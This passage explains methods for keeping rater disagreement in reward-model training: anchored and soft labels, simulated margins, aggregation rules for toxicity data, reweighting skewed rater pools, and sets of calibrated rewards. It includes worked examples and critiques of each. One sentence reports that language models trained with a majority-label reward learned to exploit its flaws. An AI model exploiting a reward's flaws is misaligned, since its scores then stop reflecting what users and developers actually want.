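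Fang and colleagues instead add two labels for each response, called anchors, which record whether it passes a low standard and whether it passes a high one. Suppose the low standard is a score of 0 and the high one is a score of 1. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the low standard and a 50% chance of passing the high one, it must have an average score of 1 and a spread of 1.

Soft labels did not consistently improve accuracy. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, a model trained on MultiPref scored 71.7% with soft labels and 75.9% with majority labels. With HelpSteer3 data, soft labels did better, at 79.4% compared with 77.7%. Anchored models scored 78.4–82.1% with MultiPref and 79.9–83.8% with HelpSteer3. But the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from LLM judges, which gave the anchored models information that the others lacked. That information may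 explain the gain, and the outside models' biases could enter the same way.

Soft labels seemed more useful in reinforcement learning. Language models trained with the majority-label reward soon got worse as they learned to exploit its flaws. Fang and colleagues do not report this problem for the soft-label reward. However, they used another reward model to score the answers, so the result doesn't show which groups of people would have preferred those answers.

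Fang and colleagues also got better results in choosing the best of several responses when they lowered each response's score in proportion to its spread. This could work against minorities with strong preferences. In the earlier example of the college-admissions chatbot, mentioning the Pell Grant helps a minority so much that the average benefit is 3.2, but the spread is 8.4. Subtracting one spread would lower this worthwhile answer's score to −5.2.

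Many preference datasets have only one vote per pair, which leaves no disagreement to keep. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to simulate it by having Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times. If $k$ of the ten judgments favor one response, the margin is $m = |k-5|/5$, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-m\big).$$

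A unanimous result gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 split gives 0.6 and an even split gives 0. The reward model therefore has to score the responses further apart when the simulated raters agree.

To test the method, three people looked at 150 pairs of responses and estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several correct answers, the method raised the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 pairs with a single correct answer, the correlation barely changed, from 0.802 to 0.799.

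These results are encouraging but weak. A gain of 0.054 on 106 pairs could be due to chance, and three people's guesses about public opinion are weaker evidence than a survey. Repeated answers from one language model may also not vary in the same way as different people's opinions. If Llama favoured one group's taste, the margins would reflect that bias.

### Aggregation rules and toxicity

Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement in their toxicity ratings. They used DPO to train the same seven language models on each version of the data and measured how far toxicity fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

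| Rule | What it keeps | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every rater's score | 0.242 |
| Average | The mean score, rounded to a whole number | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common score, with ties broken at random | 0.158 |
| Single rater | One person's score | 0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only responses that all raters scored the same | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a valuable signal and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But the rules for handling disagreement also keep very different amounts of data. Raters gave 5,475 toxicity ratings to 1,761 responses, so averaging, majority voting and using a single rater each leave at most 1,761 scores. If raters disagreed about toxicity as often as they did overall, requiring full consensus would leave only about 260. The researchers mention that consensus leaves fewer examples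 but do not report how many training pairs each rule produced.

The single-rater version suggests that the amount of data matters a great deal. It keeps strict and lenient raters' opinions in roughly their original proportions, because different people scored different responses, but it has about a third as many ratings. The reduction in toxicity fell from 0.242 to 0.146.

The results for averaging are also evidence against the researchers' explanation. Averaging discards disagreement, since scores of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three scores of 3, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The benefit may therefore come mostly from using all the ratings to reduce noise. Majority voting often fails to do this with three raters and a five-point scale. If the raters give 2, 3 and 5, no score is the most common and one is picked at random, which may be why majority voting did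 little better than a single rater.

Lower toxicity also does not imply less bias. A model trained only on the strictest raters might be the least toxic and still fail to reflect other raters' standards. A better experiment would train a model under each rule on the same number of pairs, then have women and men rate the models' answers to see whether any rule narrows the gap in their satisfaction.

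### Reweighting a skewed pool

Labels that keep every vote reflect the opinions of the rater pool, even if the pool doesn't represent the target population. In the earlier two-group example, where group A supplies 80% of the ratings, labeling by a majority vote of five gives a reward gap of 1.64. Keeping every vote lowers the gap to 0.85, but collecting more votes from the same pool would not lower it further. If the target population is evenly split between the groups, the gap should be 0.20.

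To correct the gap, the developer can weight each rating by its group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. The weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for group A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for group B.

| Group | Ratings | Votes for the brief answer | Weight | Weighted votes for the brief answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 64 | 0.625 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 6 | 2.5 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | | 55 |

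The brief answer's share falls from 70% to 55%, which brings the reward gap down to 0.20.

PAIR, the method that Eckman and colleagues tested on simulated raters of tweets, does the same by copying ratings. It multiplies the weights by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers and includes each rating that many times. Here, multiplying by 1.6 turns the weights into 1 and 4, so every group B rating appears four times. With a 70/30 pool, however, the weights become 1 and 2.33, and rounding 2.33 to 2 leaves group A with 54% of the ratings. A larger constant makes the rounding more accurate but the dataset bigger. Developers could avoid rounding by using the weights directly in the training loss.

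Reweighting makes the labels noisier because it gives more weight to fewer people. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the 100 weighted ratings above are only about as informative as 64 unweighted ones. For a single pair, one person's vote can change the result substantially. If the +3 in the original set of five votes came from group B and the other four votes came from group A, reweighting would lower the brief answer's share from 60% to 37.5%.

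The method also needs population shares from a census or a good survey, and raters must accurately report the traits used in those shares. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if those traits are related to the ratings. Demographics may not be enough, since they explain little of the variation in strictness between raters. Weighting also can't represent a group that has no raters in the pool. The PAIR simulation measured accuracy and calibration for the population as a whole, not fairness to each group.

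### One answer or several

Even if the labels preserve disagreement, the language model may end up giving nearly everyone the same answer, because reinforcement learning can turn a 55–45 split among raters into a much more lopsided split in the model's answers.

In the Malaysian ratings that Chua and colleagues collected, one prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three raters accepted a pragmatic answer, and two of them also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A single-winner rule would keep only the pragmatic answer.

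On 44 of the 107 prompts (41%), at least two answers tied for first place, so the choice of a winner was arbitrary. But ties are common with three raters. If they had accepted answers at random at the study's overall rate of 65%, about 46% of prompts would have had ties. Chua and colleagues want future training methods to preserve every valid answer, but they did not train a model to test this.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the single reward with a weighted set of reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the functions that score one response higher have a total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer it. For example, if 70% of raters prefer a brief answer to a chatty one, a function that scores brief answers higher could have a weight of 0.7 and one that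 scores chatty answers higher a weight of 0.3. The developer would then train a separate language model on each function.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward functions can be close to perfectly calibrated, although finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general. They build the set one function at a time, training each new one on the difference between the actual votes and the set's current predictions. On MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, sets of two to four functions predicted the votes with less error than the theoretical minimum for any single reward function.

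That limit is easy to beat because it assumes that a single reward predicts every rater will prefer the higher-scoring response. If raters split 70–30, that prediction has a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09, while a Bradley–Terry model can predict 70% and have no error. Even predicting a 50–50 split every time beats the limit when the average majority is below 75%, as it is on MultiPref (63%) and HelpSteer2 (74%).

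A set of rewards has a clearer advantage once a language model is trained on each, because each model can suit one taste instead of compromising between several. The developer could show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random in proportion to the rewards' weights. Random choice would suit matters of taste but not facts. If 5% of raters chose the wrong dose, a perfectly calibrated set would give 5% of its weight to rewards that score it higher, and about one user in 20 could receive the wrong answer. Halpern and colleagues show how to remove rewards that disagree with raters unusually often, but a reward that is wrong only about doses might not disagree often enough to be removed.

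The method doesn't need raters' identities, but it also can't identify groups of raters who share preferences. Suppose half of raters prefer brief answers to chatty ones, and half prefer lists to paragraphs. The vote shares would be the same whether the raters who like brevity also like lists or prefer paragraphs.

This makes a skewed rater pool harder to correct after training. If group A supplied 80% of the ratings, the rewards that favor the brief answer would have a total weight of 0.70 instead of 0.55. A developer who knew the raters' groups could reweight their ratings before training, but could not easily adjust the finished set of rewards without knowing which rewards match which group.
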